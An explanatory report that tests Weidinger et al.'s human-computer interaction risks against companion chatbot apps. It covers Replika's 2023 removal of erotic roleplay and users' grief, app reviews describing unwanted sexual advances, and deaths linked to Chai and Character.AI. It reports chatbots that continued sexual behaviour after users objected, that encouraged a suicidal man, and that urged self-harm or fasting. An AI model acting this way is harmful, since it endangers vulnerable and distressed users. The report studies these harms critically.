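# Companion chatbot apps as evidence for Weidinger et al.'s human-computer interaction harms

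## What did Weidinger et al. predict, and what would count as evidence?

Companion apps are chatbots that companies offer as friends, partners or confidants. A general assistant handles a task and stops, while a companion, as Rijo notes in *Explaining companion chatbot* (2026), keeps up a persistent character in a continuing relationship. Three such apps, Replika, Character.AI and Chai, have drawn much of the research, press coverage and litigation. People have credited them with easing loneliness and blamed them for dependence, heartbreak and several deaths.

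In 2021, before most people had heard of companion chatbot apps, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). The paper sorts 21 risks from language models, the text-predicting systems behind modern chatbots, into six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and automation, access and environmental harms. Risk area V, human-computer interaction harms, is about people who talk with a "conversational agent", meaning any system that engages a user through dialogue. Its harms come from users "overly trusting the language model, or treating it as human-like".

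Weidinger et al. label each risk "observed" or "anticipated." Observed risks are well-documented problems that already need a remedy. Anticipated risks are more tentative and still need work to establish how likely the harm is and in what circumstances it becomes a serious concern.

### The three risks of area V

Anthropomorphising means responding to a system as if it had human traits. Weidinger and colleagues anticipated that it would lead to overreliance, in which people trust or depend on a system beyond what it can safely do. In a short dialogue they invented as an illustration, a user feels anxious and sad, wonders whether they need therapy or a friend, and asks for help. The chatbot replies, "Of course, I'm a fully qualified CBT practitioner" (cognitive behavioural therapy), and starts asking questions.

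They also anticipated that conversation would create new ways to exploit users' trust. For example, if a user asks what to cook and the chatbot asks about their mood, the answer gives the company a record of it. People may confide in a chatbot because it seems human, or because they know it isn't and don't expect it to judge them. Whoever holds the information could use it for surveillance or to build addictive products. Weidinger and colleagues added that a conversational agent, like a video site's recommender system, could encourage people to spend more time on it than is good for them.

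Only the remaining risk, gender and ethnic stereotyping, was labelled "observed". The evidence came largely from voice assistants. In one study of five South Korean assistants, all had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. Most voice assistants and customer-service chatbots of the time did not use language models, so even the evidence for the best-documented risk in area V came mostly from older technology.

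A later, shorter conference version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), split the exploitation of trust into two risks, for a total of four.

| 2021 report | 2022 version |
|---|---|
| Anthropomorphising leads to overreliance or unsafe use (anticipated) | The same risk (anticipated) |
| Exploiting user trust, nudging or manipulation (anticipated) | Exploiting trust to reach private information (anticipated) |
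| | Nudging, deception or manipulation (anticipated) |
| Stereotypes through implied gender or ethnic identity (observed) | The same risk (observed) |

The labels also changed slightly. In 2022, "observed" meant that there was already evidence of the risk in language models, and "anticipated" meant that there was no such evidence yet but the risk seemed likely enough to deserve attention. "Observed" therefore requires less evidence than "well-documented". One solid case might be enough to move a risk from anticipated to observed, but it wouldn't show how often the harm occurs.

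### From human-like language to harm

The overreliance risk is a causal chain. A system produces fluent natural language, which until recently only people did. The user infers that it has other human traits, such as empathy, sound reasoning or a stable identity, and so trusts it more than they should. They then turn to it for something like psychotherapy. Harm follows if the system gives a bad answer, or if the user discovers that it never had the empathy or stable identity they inferred. Weidinger and colleagues mentioned this second kind of harm, disappointment, only briefly in 2021, but it turned out to matter a good deal for companion apps.

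The predicted harms don't require users to mistake the software for a person. Weidinger and colleagues use the term "mindless" anthropomorphism, borrowed from a 2012 paper by Kim and Sundar, for responding socially to a human-like chatbot while knowing it is software. If Weidinger and colleagues are right, a notice reminding users that they are talking to an AI will not prevent those harms on its own.

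Experimenters have since tested some of the links and found that human-like language makes a system seem more human. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight versions of a decision-support AI agent that differed in name, picture and writing style. Writing style mattered most, but the agent's design accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in how human-like people found it.

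The link between seeming human and earning trust looks weaker. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries chatted for a few minutes with versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The most human-like version had a first name, varied its reply speed, used emojis and showed warmth. People rated it more human-like than the plainest version and sent it more messages. But in a game where they could entrust points to the chatbot, they gave the two versions practically the same amount. In exploratory results, reported trust rose in Brazil and fell in Japan under some of the human-like designs.

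These chats were about everyday subjects such as food, which is very different from confiding in a chatbot for months. Entrusting points in a game also differs from taking a chatbot's advice about one's mental health. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that each step in the chain automatically leads to the next.

In an earlier part of the same research, 1,100 people in ten countries rated the chatbot on a scale, and 78 percent called it empathetic and 75 percent called it conscious. When they described in their own words what had seemed human or not, 5.5 percent mentioned empathy and fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. They wrote about the flow of the conversation and the speed of the replies. Some of the empathy and consciousness that people attribute to chatbots in surveys may therefore come from being asked about them.

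### What the taxonomies left out

Weidinger and her co-authors wrote very little about companions. In 2021 they mentioned "companionship agents" in passing, in a list of possible future products that also included care robots and educational assistants. They excluded risks that depend on specific applications. In 2022 they made an exception for general conversational agents, but gave psychotherapy chatbots as an example of what they had left out, which seems inconsistent with their therapist dialogue from 2021. Companion apps are therefore a test of the mechanism in area V, in a setting where one would expect it to be strong, rather than of any forecast about the apps.

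The 2021 report also does not weigh benefits against harms, so a companion app that comforts many of its users does not contradict it. That comfort still matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether the apps should exist.

Two years later, Weidinger co-wrote a paper more directly relevant to companion apps. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) treats emotional attachment, as well as trust, as a route to harm. On this account, a person may come to rely on a chatbot because they feel close to it, whether or not they think it is competent. Harm is therefore possible even if human-like design does not increase trust in a four-minute chat.

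Three of the five near-term harms in the 2024 paper (loss of privacy, manipulation and overreliance) carry over from the earlier lists. "Violated expectations" develops the brief remark about disappointment into a separate harm. A user who has come to see a chatbot as a friend or partner may feel betrayed when it behaves out of character. The other new harm is a false sense of responsibility, in which users feel guilty about neglecting a chatbot's supposed needs and check on it compulsively. Akbulut and colleagues discussed Replika by name, including users' distress after its developers changed its behaviour. More speculatively, they worried that people might come to prefer chatbots' company to other people's. They also called for studies that follow users over time, because a single session can't show how attachment grows.

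*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 74 existing frameworks, keeps Weidinger et al.'s category of human-computer interaction harms as one of its seven domains of risk. Its entry for overreliance now covers emotional dependence and "inappropriate relationships" with AI systems.

### The three apps

Replika, made by Luka, gives each user a single companion with a name and a customisable avatar. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, describe it as the most popular companion chatbot in the United States and cite a 35 percent rise in users during the COVID pandemic. Because one character persists for months or years, Replika is the natural place to look for harm to users when a companion stops seeming like the same character.

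Character.AI offers many characters, and users chat with AI versions of their favourites, as PYMNTS describes it in *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and the Character.AI Team wrote in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform would keep running while a court supervised a sale.

Chai, from Chai Research, similarly lets users build chatbots and talk with ones that other users have made. It became widely known in 2023, when press reports linked one of its chatbots to a user's death.

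### What each kind of evidence can show

A survey might find that people who use companion apps are lonelier than people who don't. The apps may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have turned to the apps for company, which is the reason many users give. The second explanation is a selection effect, meaning that app use and loneliness go together because of who signs up. The more general problem is the missing counterfactual, because nobody can observe the same person over the same months without the app.

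A news report can establish that something happened, such as a company changing its product on a certain day or a user talking with a chatbot for weeks before a crisis. One well-sourced case may be enough to count a harm as "observed" in the 2022 sense. But reporters seldom write about users to whom nothing happened, so no number of news stories can establish the rate of harm.

A legal complaint is one side's account. A US judge who allows a civil case to go ahead usually only assumes, for the sake of argument, that the alleged facts are true, and a settlement typically ends the case without any finding. Lawsuits can still yield good evidence, because a court can make a company hand over chat logs and internal documents that no reporter could get. A log shows what the chatbot wrote, but whether it changed what the person did next still has to be inferred, and that is often the point in dispute.

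Comparing the same people before and after a change removes part of the selection problem. The method works best when the change is sudden and users did not choose it, as when Replika restricted erotic roleplay in February 2023. However, other events at the time could also explain any difference. Guingrich and Graziano describe a four-week study by Fang and colleagues (2025) in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT every day and ended up slightly less lonely but also socialising slightly less. Every participant used the chatbot, so both shifts may reflect something else that affected everyone during those weeks. Those who talked longest were also lonelier and more dependent, but participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum, so this comparison has the selection problem again.

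A randomized experiment can estimate how users would have fared without a companion chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. Four weeks later, among those who answered a follow-up survey, 22 percent of the Replika group said they had kept using it, compared with 62 percent for the word games. This is evidence against the view that companion apps hook everyone who tries them.

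The same experiment also gives area V some support. People who anthropomorphised Replika more reported a larger effect on their social lives, and tended to describe that effect as positive. But the experiment randomised only who got Replika, not how much they anthropomorphised it, so this correlation doesn't establish that anthropomorphism caused the effect.

The participants also did not much resemble the users in the news stories. They were paid to take part, and most had not been looking for a companion, as far as anyone knows. The experimenters asked them not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which was a reasonable precaution but removed much of the behaviour that the privacy risk depends on. Three weeks is also short for an attachment that may take months to form.

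Small trials are also unlikely to detect rare harms. If a serious harm befell one user in a thousand, there would be only about a 7.5 percent chance of seeing even one case among the 78 people who completed the Replika arm. No ethics board would approve an experiment designed to cause one. Researchers therefore have to study the gravest outcomes through individual cases, company records and population statistics.

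## What did Replika's removal of erotic roleplay show?

In February 2023, Luka abruptly stopped Replika's chatbots from engaging in erotic roleplay (ERP), meaning sexual or romantic text exchanges. The change was close to an experiment on harms less serious than death. Some users had spent years with the same companion.

### Seven weeks in 2023

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, Garante privacy, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy, and announced the order the next day. In the order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), the authority cited press reports of tests in which Replika gave children wholly unsuitable replies. It also found that the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users who then said they were children. Luka advertised Replika as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety,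 which the authority thought could increase the risk to emotionally vulnerable people.

The order covered only Italy and did not require Luka to remove sexual content. But users elsewhere soon noticed that their Replikas deflected sexual messages. Vice reported that month that a typical reply was "let's change the subject". Some users found that the chatbot no longer seemed to know who they were. One wrote that it was "like losing a best friend". Moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

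According to PC Gamer, Luka put out no official notice about erotic roleplay. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder and chief executive, had mentioned "additional safety measures and filters" on Reddit but didn't say what they were. The filter was erratic for a while. When Vice's reporter tested it, the chatbot mostly deflected requests for sex one Tuesday and was more responsive the next day.

Tong's March article *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* describes Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver who had "married" his Replika, Lily Rose, in the app. He called her "a shell of her former self" and said the worst part was the isolation, because he didn't know how to tell anyone he was grieving. Another user, Andrew McCarroll, said of his Replika, "The person I knew is gone." Both men had wives who knew about the chatbots.

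On 24 March Kuyda announced that anyone who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the old version. She wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Newer users would not get ERP, though Luka planned a separate app for romance. Butterworth restored Lily Rose at three in the morning. Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back by the next day (Inquirer Technology, *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, 2023). One day is a short time, and the eligible users presumably included many who had never used ERP or had stopped opening the app. Still, the figure is a reason not to take the forums as typical of Replika's users.

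### The dispute over the cause

Kuyda told Tong that neither the Italian order nor pressure from investors had prompted the filter. She wanted to set safety standards and allow nothing beyond "PG-13 romance". "We never promised any adult content," she said, and users had started having conversations that Replika "wasn't originally built for". She told Motherboard, Vice's technology section, that generative AI had come to produce 80 to 90 percent of the conversation, and that when users turned romantic the chatbot sometimes took things further. The Decoder quotes her as doubting that the company could yet make a generative model both unfiltered and safe for everyone.

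Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, disagreed. He told Tong that sexting and roleplay were part of the business model, and that Replika put more emphasis on such content after seeing that it could increase subscriptions. Rodichev had left to run another chatbot company, so he had an interest in the matter. But Kuyda herself acknowledged that Luka had briefly advertised "NSFW" (not suitable for work) pictures and experimented with sending users "hot selfies". She didn't consider the pictures sexual because the avatars were not fully naked. Vice described ERP as part of a $70-a-year tier, which Luka promoted with ads aimed at lonely people. Luka had sold sexual content, whatever it first meant Replika to be, and users had reason to think they had paid for it.

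It is harder to say whether the Italian order caused the removal. The timing suggests it, and so does a letter that Luka sent to the authority on 31 March 2023, which Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) summarises. In it, Luka asked the authority to lift the order and listed what it had done in response, including restricting sexual conversations to users active on 1 February. That describes the arrangement after the partial restoration, not the original filter, and a company seeking leniency may credit a regulator with changes it would have made anyway. Even so, the letter casts some doubt on Kuyda's statement, two weeks earlier, that the clean-up had nothing to do with Italy.

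The authority suspended its order in June 2023 on condition that Luka add age checks and improve its privacy policy. Luka also promised to offer Italian users romantic but not sexual content. In May 2025 the authority announced a €5 million fine in *AI: The Italian Data Protection Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"* (Garante privacy). It had found that in February 2023 Luka had no age verification, an inadequate privacy policy and no identified legal basis for processing users' data. The age checks were still deficient in 2025. An appeal was pending, and the authority had opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model. All the breaches concern data protection, so the fine is not evidence that Replika or the loss of ERP damaged anyone's mental health.

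### Measuring the loss

The main research on the event is *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024). They ran two surveys of Replika users, analysed Reddit posts and conducted two randomised experiments about imaginary updates. They attribute the grief to "identity discontinuity", a user's sense that a companion changed by an update is no longer the same one.

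For their first survey, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 101 people from Replika forums on Reddit and asked them to rate eight relationships for closeness, support and satisfaction. Replika scored higher than a close friend, a colleague or a favourite app on all three, and lower only than a close family member. However, the respondents felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands. The researchers suggest that the respondents may be more reclusive than most people, in which case Replika's high rank partly reflects how distant they felt from other people.

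The second survey asked 120 users to rate, on a 100-point scale, how they would feel if various things ceased to exist. Expected mourning averaged 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. The gap between Replika and the brand was moderate (d = 0.57, where d is the difference in standard deviations and 0.8 is conventionally large). Users expected to be as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing their Replika, with both averaging 75, but they expected to mourn the Replika more.

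These were guesses about future feelings, and people often overestimate how badly a loss will affect them. Recruitment was also a problem, because Kuyda helped to post the second survey on Replika's official Reddit and Discord channels, where loyal users gather. Its respondents' average age was 52, compared with 31 in the first survey, so at least one of the samples must be unrepresentative of Replika's users, and probably both are.

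For the third study, which dealt with the real event, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023 and used software to classify the sentiment of each. The forums averaged 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before 3 February, and 60 positive and 141 negative afterwards (d = 1.16). The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by one point across the same dates in 2022 and by four around a different Replika update in June 2023. Two of the researchers also read 100 of the posts the software had classed as sad. The sadness was explicit in 65 of them. In 60 the writer linked it to changes in their Replika, and in 40 to losing the companion altogether.

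The update almost certainly caused the wave of distress on the forums. Users did not choose its date, the comparison with 2022 makes a seasonal pattern unlikely, and posters blamed the update for their distress. De Freitas and colleagues call their study correlational, which seems too cautious a description of its main result.

The mental health result is weaker. Posts containing phrases such as "I feel alone" rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of all posts. Such phrases are not enough to diagnose a mental health problem. The people who posted in February may not have been the same people who posted in January, and some may have come to the forum only because they were upset. The 3,784 people who posted over the two months were also only about 0.2 percent of the 2 million users Replika said it had, so the posts cannot show how common the grief was.

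The two experiments recruited people through Prolific, a survey platform, and so avoided the Reddit problem. In the first, 320 users of companion apps read about an imaginary update. Some learned that their companion was the same as before, and others that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Some in each group also read that they could go back to the old version. The average mourning scores, out of 100, were:

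| Imaginary update | No way back | Option to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

People mourned much more when their companion turned cold, and the option to restore the old one removed only part of this increase (d = 0.44). But the same offer increased mourning among people whose companion had not changed, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change.

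The last experiment tested how 302 users reacted to updates meant as improvements. Mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed and 21 when the companion became better at language (d = 0.36). It reached 40 when the companion could talk with thousands of people at once and was "deeply in love" with over 600 of them (d = 1.01). Participants agreed that both updates made the app more capable, but what an update meant for the relationship seems to have bothered them most. A company could therefore cause grief with a change its engineers consider an improvement.

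Strictly, both experiments show only that reading about a changed companion causes people to expect to mourn. The evidence that identity discontinuity is the reason is less secure, because participants rated it on the same page as their mourning, and De Freitas and colleagues departed from their preregistered mediation analysis in the first experiment. Data from real users offer some support. According to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a survey soon after the ERP update found more mourning and worse wellbeing among users who thought their Replika's identity had changed.

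*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a later version of the research that adds a comparison with OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both updates caused a backlash on Reddit, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that the companion's persona was entirely gone. This is consistent with people grieving more for a companion than for a general assistant. However, Replika had also removed a whole category of conversation, so the updates differed in more than the type of app.

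De Freitas argues that such bonds are psychological attachments, comparable to those with parents or partners. Other psychologists are unconvinced. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that did not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Replika's users grieved whichever view is right, but their grief is not proof of a disorder.

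### The users who wanted it to stop

While some users mourned the loss of erotic roleplay, others had complained about it since at least 2021. Motherboard reported that Replikas had tried to start sexual roleplay with people who said they weren't interested and some who said they were underage. One man told Vice that his chatbot had tried to act out a rape scene after he told it to stop.

For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi of Drexel University looked for such complaints in 154,315 Google Play reviews of Replika written between 2017 and 2023. They set aside very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 that software rated as negative. They then used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out 1,040 that seemed to describe unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot. They read all of these and discarded 240 that the model had picked by mistake, which left 800.

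In 22 percent of the 800 reviews, the reviewer described inappropriate behaviour that persisted, often after they had objected. Another 13 percent were about the chatbot sending unwanted photos or asking for photos. In 11 percent, the behaviour continued even though the user had tried to prevent it, for instance by choosing a non-romantic relationship or telling the chatbot to stop. Another 12 percent complained of marketing that used sexual content to entice them, which is more evidence against Kuyda's account of what Luka had promised. Many reviewers had wanted a friend or something like a therapist, and described disgust, disappointment and sometimes serious distress.

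The 800 complaints make up about 2 percent of the negative reviews. This doesn't give the rate of harassment among users, because most users never write a review and the researchers had no chat logs to check the accounts against. They also read few of the reviews that the model had not flagged, so they probably missed some complaints. But 800 similar accounts from people with no obvious reason to coordinate are good evidence that the behaviour happened repeatedly.

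Replika's sexual behaviour therefore harmed some users, and its removal harmed others. Read alone, the app reviews suggest that Luka should have filtered sexual content much sooner, while the Reddit posts from February 2023 suggest that it should never have done so. The complaints are compatible, because the reviewers had received sexual messages they had not asked for, while the Reddit users had lost, without warning, something they had chosen and often paid for. The March arrangement was better than the February one in this respect, since it at least let users who had joined before the removal decide.

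### Did area V foresee this?

Weidinger and colleagues were largely right about the psychology. They expected people to infer that a chatbot has a stable identity, and McCarroll's phrase "the person I knew" is a clear example. They also expected people to respond this way while knowing that the chatbot was software, as Replika's users did. Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321 after the update, which indicates that users knew Replika was a product.

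Their account of the harm fits less well because it treats disappointment as the result of the user's own mistake. Many Replika users were right, for practical purposes, that their companion had a consistent character until Luka changed it. If they were mistaken, it was about how secure that character was, since a company could alter it overnight. "Disappointment" also seems too mild, given that users in the second survey distinguished it from mourning.

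None of the risks in area V covers a company altering or withdrawing a system that people have come to depend on. The closest is the exploitation of trust, but that risk is about a company profiting from users' trust, whereas Luka faced demands for refunds. The omission is understandable because the taxonomy set aside application-specific risks, but the harm could have been foreseen. A Replika update had already wiped users' accumulated history in December 2020, a year before Weidinger et al.'s report, and *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) describes the reaction on Reddit as grief. The "violated expectations" that Akbulut and colleagues added in 2024 closely match the ERP episode, but they were writing after it happened.

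The unwanted advances fit area V even less, because a user can be upset by sexual messages that won't stop without trusting the chatbot or seeing it as human. The advances are closer to toxic language, which is in the first of the taxonomy's six areas, although users who had wanted a friend may have felt betrayed too.

Trying to prevent the harms that area V does predict may also hurt users. In July 2026 a Chinese government policy took effect that banned AI services "that lead to emotional dependence". By September, some users were describing an "emotional void", according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). The more people depend on a companion, the stronger the case for intervening, but the more an abrupt intervention is likely to hurt them. A gradual or well-explained ending might hurt less, but *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong,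 Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), which examined how these relationships end, found that no platform had deliberately designed one.

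## Did companion chatbots contribute to the deaths linked to them?

The Replika update upset many people at once on a known date, so researchers could compare what users wrote before and after it. The deaths linked to companion apps happened one at a time, and the evidence about them consists mainly of chat logs, relatives' accounts and court papers.

Some users of any popular app will die by suicide whatever the app does. Kentucky's Attorney General, in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), cites a figure of over 20 million monthly users for Character.AI. At roughly the world average of 9 suicides a year per 100,000 people, about 1,800 of them would die by suicide each year. Even a conversation about suicide shortly before a death could be a coincidence. In October 2025 OpenAI said that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users discussed suicide each week, according to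 JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Better evidence would be what the chatbot wrote, how the person responded and how they were doing before they started using it.

### The Belgian case

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man in his thirties who had spent six weeks talking with "Eliza", a chatbot on the Chai app. The article, *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), uses the pseudonyms Pierre for the man and Claire for his widow. Pierre was a health researcher with two young children. Over about two years he had become obsessed with climate change, lost hope in any human solution, and turned to religion and artificial intelligence.

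Claire found the conversations after his death and let the newspaper read them. Eliza almost always went along with Pierre's reasoning and never contradicted him. When he worried about what would become of his wife and children, it replied that they were dead. It told him it felt he loved it more than he loved Claire. According to Claire, he proposed sacrificing himself if Eliza would save humanity. In their last exchange, the chatbot asked why he had not acted sooner on his wish to die, and whether he still wanted to join it.

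"If it wasn't for Eliza, he would still be here," Claire said. Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* reports that a psychiatrist who had treated Pierre agreed. The chatbot's founder told La Libre that his team was working to improve its safety, and users who expressed suicidal thoughts began receiving a message directing them to prevention services.

Tim Verheyden, a journalist at the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, thought the story was too simple. VRT had known about the case for weeks and had planned to interview Claire. Before the interview, it asked the family's intermediary whether Pierre had had psychological problems before he found Eliza, whether he might have been psychotic and whether he was taking medication that can affect behaviour. The intermediary dismissed the questions as "intrusive" and "sensational", and the interview never took place. Verheyden also pointed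 out that La Libre had published only a very small part of six weeks of conversation. He wrote that the extract showed, if anything, that the chatbot did not stop the man.

Verheyden was right about the gaps, although La Libre partly answered his first question. A year earlier, long before Pierre found Eliza, Claire had urged him to go to a hospital emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or prescribe treatment. So he was already unwell enough to alarm his wife. But Verheyden's reading of the extract seems too lenient, because the chatbot asked a suicidal man why he hadn't acted sooner, which is worse than failing to stop him.

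Eliza probably made Pierre's condition worse, but whether he would have lived without it is much less certain. Claire and the psychiatrist knew him well, but neither could know what would have happened without Eliza. The unpublished conversations might strengthen or weaken their view.

### The death of Sewell Setzer

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both had worked before starting the company. Nobody seems to have disputed that Setzer used Character.AI or that he died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. Most other details of the case come from Garcia's complaint, as summarised in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida.

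Garcia alleged that her son started using the app in April 2023 and became addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He withdrew to his bedroom and left his school's junior basketball team. In his journal he wrote that he could not go a day without the character Daenerys Targaryen, and that both of them got "really depressed" when they were apart. A therapist who did not know about Character.AI diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media.

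Setzer's parents took away his phone five days before his death because they were worried about his mental health and behaviour. According to the complaint, they did not know what he had been doing on the app. He found the phone and told the Daenerys character that he could come home to it right away. The chatbot urged him to, and he died soon afterwards.

The messages are stronger evidence than the word "addicted", which is Garcia's interpretation, but they are ambiguous. "Come home" does not mention death and could be an ordinary line in a fantasy story, though anyone who knew how Setzer was doing might have taken it very differently. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Garcia alleged the platform did not respond adequately when Setzer began to express thoughts of self-harm. If so, the company had a chance to intervene before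 the last conversation.

In one exchange that Garcia quoted, Setzer told the Daenerys character that the world was cruel and that he felt meaningless in it, but that he would keep living and try to get back to her. This complicates Garcia's account, because the attachment may have helped keep him alive for a while. It doesn't show that the app was harmless, since a boy whose reason for living is a chatbot depends on it far more than is safe.

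Setzer also chatted with a character described as a "licensed CBT therapist", much like the therapist in the dialogue that Weidinger and colleagues had invented. But the District Court noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that her son believed the therapist characters were licensed. The case shows that such chatbots existed and that a troubled teenager used one, but not that he relied on its supposed qualifications.

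Garcia alleged that her son thought the characters were real. That allegation goes beyond what Weidinger and colleagues expected, which was that people would respond socially to software even when they knew it was software.

### The order of May 2025

All the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's claims because the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes their argument that courts had "consistently" dismissed such claims against media and technology companies, including claims over a minor's suicide. The defendants also argued that product liability law did not apply to Character.AI because it was a service, and that they had no special relationship with Setzer that gave them a duty to prevent his death. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

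Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 that Garcia had alleged enough for most of her claims to proceed, including claims against Google, which had supplied computing services and, according to Garcia, some of the underlying technology. Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because any outrageous conduct had been directed at Setzer, not his mother.

Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its characters' human mannerisms or its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. This distinction may be hard to apply to a chatbot. For example, Garcia complained that characters wrote "Uhm" and stuttered to seem nervous, which is a design choice but also part of what the characters say.

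Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) were speech, and she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that they were. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. She left the question open, so the defendants could have raised it again later in the case.

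A court filing on 7 January 2026 announced a settlement. Duffy reports that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Together the cases involved two teenagers' suicides and other injuries, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Nolan, in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026), found no admission of liability in the filings.

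The court dismissed Garcia's case that month, as Mealey's reported in *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026), and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. In February, lawyers were still arguing over fees from what Law360 called a "pending settlement".

The dismissal followed from the settlement and was not a ruling on Garcia's claims. The companies may have settled without accepting those claims, since a company might pay to avoid bad publicity or an unfavourable precedent. A family might settle to avoid a public trial about their child's mental health. At a trial, experts could have argued over Setzer's diagnosis, his use of the app and the other pressures in his life. The messages and the journal make it plausible that Character.AI contributed to his death in a way that a court would recognise, but without a trial,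 nobody has tested this.

### Kentucky's unredacted complaint

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders in January 2026 in a consumer protection case about the app as a whole. Many of the specific allegations were blacked out in the public version of the complaint. On 7 October the state filed an unredacted version, which Horwitz described in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (2026).

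The newly public passages quote chats from 2025. One chatbot insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and recommended dangerous fasting. Another encouraged someone who was thinking about self-harm. The state alleges that at least some of the users were children, but Horwitz cautions that the circumstances of the chats "are not clear". If investigators posed as users to test the chatbots, the chats show what the app could produce, but not that a vulnerable person received it. Even if the users were genuine, Horwitz's account does not connect any of these chats to a death.

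The complaint also cites an email from March 2025, more than a year after Setzer's death, in which a user told Character.AI's help centre that a chatbot had mocked their mental illness and urged them to kill themselves. This is still one person's report, but unlike the chats, it suggests that the company had received at least one direct warning about such replies.

### Users who say Replika kept them alive

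Some people credit a companion app with preventing their suicide. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them, or 3 percent, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that Replika was "almost certainly" the sole reason they had not taken their own life on at least one occasion.

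These students make the same kind of claim as Claire, but in the opposite direction. They know their own state of mind best, but they can't know what they would have done without Replika. Nobody had asked the students about this directly, so others may have had similar experiences and not mentioned them.

The survey is much less informative about harm. People who had died could not answer it, and people who had given up on Replika within a month were not eligible. It also included nobody of Setzer's age. Maples and colleagues found no clear pattern of negative outcomes, although one student described depending on Replika for their mental health. They warned that selection bias could have affected the responses. The thirty reports therefore can't be compared with the known deaths to tell whether companion apps prevent more deaths than they cause.

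When the students answered in late 2021, Replika was also quite different from Eliza. It combined a language model with scripts that clinical psychologists had written for common therapeutic conversations, and it immediately referred users who mentioned suicidal thoughts to crisis lines. Chai seems to have added a similar message only after Pierre's death. These precautions may account for some of what the students valued, although many also praised Replika for always being available and not judging them.

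The thirty students were more likely than the others to see Replika as human-like. If seeing a chatbot as human-like makes people confide in it, confiding might help a suicidal person when the chatbot responds well and endanger them when it doesn't. But a one-time survey can't show whether seeing Replika as human-like led to the benefit or came from it.

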